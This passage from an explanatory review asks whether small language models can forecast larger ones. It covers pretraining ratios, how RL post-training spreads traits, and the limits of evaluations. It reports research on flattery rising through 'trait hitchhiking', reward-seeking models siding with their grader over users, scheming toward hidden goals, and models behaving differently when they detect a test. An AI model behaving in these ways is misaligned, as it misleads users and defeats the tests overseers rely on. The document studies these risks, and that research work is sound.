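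The same held when the amount of data or the size of the model varied instead of training time. In the size comparison, each of 60 models trained on 10 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter fell from about 25 for the smallest model to under 2 for the largest. The data comparison used one model size with 1 to 35 billion tokens, which also changed the ratio. These experiments explain how a smooth curve can arise, but do not test whether a small and a large model at a matched ratio learn the same tokens at the same fraction of the run.

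Two models with the same average loss can still differ in what they have learned. If each has learned 80% of the tokens, and all tokens count equally, their losses are the same, but the tokens that both have learned could make up anywhere from 60% to 80% of the total. One model could have a skill that depends on a few thousand tokens while the other lacks it, without a visible difference in loss.

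Two results suggest that the order of learning is not random. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on the example tokens that Wang and colleagues examined dropped at similar times, which fits earlier findings by Tyler Chang and colleagues. Wang's team also used learning times from one run to reweight the training data of another. From step 2,000, they gave more weight to documents with many tokens that the first model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. Learning times thus seem to depend largely on the text, although both runs in this test used the same small architecture.

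Models with the same loss can also differ in ways that don't show up in their loss on any validation token. Earlier sections described such differences in quantization, fine-tuning, memorization and test answers. Average loss is a good summary of what training optimizes, but these other properties must be measured separately.

### Training after pretraining

All the candidate quantities so far describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user, depend strongly on this later training.

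Pretraining ratios do not apply directly to RL. D/N compares the size of a fixed data set with that of the model, but in RL the model generates its own training data, which changes as the model changes. A 10,000-token answer may also receive a single reward, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much information the update contains. Batch size and gradient noise are still meaningful, but neither determines which behaviour the reward favours.

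Several researchers have tried to describe RL by how often a trait appears in a model's answers. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation that biologists already use for natural selection, where it carries the name of George Price. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes the probability of that answer. Then

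change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s,

provided that the trait score of a given answer does not itself change.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. The share of flattering answers rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and this increase of 0.05 equals the covariance between flattery and the multiplier. The reward doesn't have to include flattery for this to happen. Flattering answers only have to score better, for example because the user's suggestion is usually right. Soubki and colleagues call this effect "trait hitchhiking".

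They first tested the equation on a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on the quality of the answer, yet a trait correlated with quality became more common and one correlated with poor quality became rarer. They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The hint was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in how much a wrong hint pulled the model towards the suggested answer.

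The close match is unsurprising because the equation holds for almost any change in probabilities, just as a bank balance always changes by deposits minus withdrawals. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so the covariance can only be measured after the update. A developer can use it to forecast a large run only if its value on a small model carries over. Soubki and colleagues used a single model size for the language experiment and did not test this.

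### The variety of training environments

A possible control variable for RL is the variety of training environments, the tasks in which a model earns its reward. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that instead of simply doing the task.

A toy model shows how this could work. In each environment, a model can earn reward through a local skill or through reward-seeking. Three kinds of quantity determine which wins: the initial advantage of one approach over the other, how quickly each improves with practice, and how much of the improvement in one environment transfers to the rest.

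To see the effect of transfer, suppose a run divides 1,000 units of training equally among its environments. A local skill helps only in the environment where the model practises it, while 5% of each gain in reward-seeking carries over to every other environment.

| Number of environments | Training per environment | Effective training of a local skill | Effective training of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
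| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 136 |
| 101 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 59 |

Both numbers fall as the number of environments grows, but reward-seeking goes from having no advantage to a sixfold advantage. With enough environments, it can prevail even if it was initially rare. In the simulations, the number of environments needed rose as a power of its initial rarity. If m is the number of environments and p₀ is the initial probability of reward-seeking, the outcome then depends on a combination such as p₀ × m^q. This has the same form as Barenblatt's second kind of similarity, in which dimensional analysis cannot determine the exponent q.

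Such a group would be a counterpart to the pretraining ratios, but its weakness is that the number of environments, though dimensionless, depends on how one counts them. A hundred arithmetic exercises with different numbers may amount to one environment, while three very different games may amount to three. The important quantity in the model is the transfer between environments, which researchers would have to measure. The model also assumes that getting better at the task directly does not help a reward-seeker, and that transfers add up. *Physics of RL* therefore proposes tests on small language models, in which experimenters could measure or even set the initial advantage and the transfer.

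Training may not favour every strategy that is widely useful. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues informally that training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more circumstances. It adds a complication for scheming, in which a model seeks reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal. A schemer must keep checking whether seeking reward still serves that goal. If it always does during training, the check has no effect and may fade. The variety of training situations would then not be enough to determine whether scheming or seeking reward for its own sake survives.

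### Different outcomes from similar training

An experiment with 60 runs of one model shows how much can vary when every ratio is the same. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model for 600 steps per run. Every run started from the same weights and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, and this rating was the reward. Half of the runs used one wording of the rating question, and half used another.

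Before training, the model always denied having feelings. Afterwards, some runs produced models that claimed feelings, while others produced a party loyalist, a devotee of the universe or a model that called its own draft complete and perfect. This is a clear case in which matching size, data and compute did not determine behaviour. However, it is a toy project, and its reward makes divergence unusually easy because any early preference raises its own score. Outcomes should depend less on chance when problems have fixed correct answers.

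Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes how traits that are already common tend to gain the most during RL, which can amplify small initial differences. Two models with equal pretraining loss but slightly different traits might therefore behave very differently after RL.

Other evidence suggests that training is more predictable within a run. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the dominant part of the weight change grows linearly during RL, in 13 language models and with 10 algorithms. By extrapolating from an early part of training, they sped it up by as much as 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. This method predicts the later part of a run from its own beginning, so it gives no rule for moving from one model size to another. Good reasoning scores also do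 not establish that other behaviour is the same.

Comparisons between model sizes suggest that similar improvements can have different causes. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied models that answer questions by searching for documents, using two sizes from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. Selvendran divided the task into reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and extracting the answer, then tested all 16 ways of assigning these parts to the model from before or after reinforcement learning. In larger models and those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from extracting answers. Smaller base models depended on reasoning and search decisions improving together. The experiment did not examine the families' pretraining ratios, so size may not be the only cause.

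Results on reward-seeking also differ between models. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in an RL run sided more with their grader when they learned that its criteria conflicted with what their users or developers wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Because the two models differ in size, data and RL training, neither result shows whether reward-seeking rises with size when the recipe stays the same.

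### The case for inference from small models

Bu and colleagues held tokens per parameter and the AdamW timescale fixed and predicted a larger model's loss curve to within half a percent. Benchmark scores also followed shared curves. Networks with muP agree on individual predictions early in training, and when a model learns each token seems to depend largely on the text. If the data determine most of what a model learns, and matched ratios keep the pace of learning comparable, then a small model is a reasonable guide to the next larger one.

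A careful developer would train models of several sizes with matched ratios, measure how often each shows some behaviour, and extrapolate the trend, rather than copy a value from one small model. This accounts for remaining differences between sizes, much as engineers used a separate calculation to correct for the wrong friction in Froude's ship models. Matching the ratios rules out changes in them as an explanation for the trend. In Pythia, a trend across sizes mixes the effect of size with a 170-fold change in tokens per parameter.

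This approach should work best for common behaviour on inputs that resemble the training data, and over a modest range of sizes. It could extend to RL if quantities such as transfer between environments turn out similar in small and large models. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to take this form, predicting coarse averages accurately without trying to describe every detail.

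### The case against

Safety often depends on details that averages omit. Suppose a larger model behaves differently on one token in 100,000, and its loss on that token changes by 5. The average loss changes by 0.00005, about one-sixtieth of the variation between random seeds in the weight-decay experiments, so comparing loss curves could not detect the difference. Direct testing also requires many samples, since it takes about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one answer in 100,000.

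Larger models also acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, and some of these change how a model responds to a test. Researchers at OpenAI note that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A small model that cannot tell a test from real use will behave the same way in both. Its good behaviour in a test is no evidence about a larger model that can tell the difference, even if their pretraining ratios match closely.

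Engineers can use the Reynolds number to determine whether the flow is turbulent in a pipe of any size. Researchers have not found a training ratio that similarly predicts situational awareness or deception. Matching tokens per parameter keeps two models at comparable points on their own loss curves, but the larger model's curve ends at a lower loss, where it may have learned things that the smaller one never learns.

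Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) cites this problem as a reason to change its research focus. It says evaluations are useful for generating hypotheses but "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo Research now prioritises studying how trends such as greater situational awareness and RL on longer tasks shape behaviour. This approach still involves inferring from weaker systems to stronger ones, but it tracks the abilities and training pressures that could produce deception. None of the pretraining ratios measures these.
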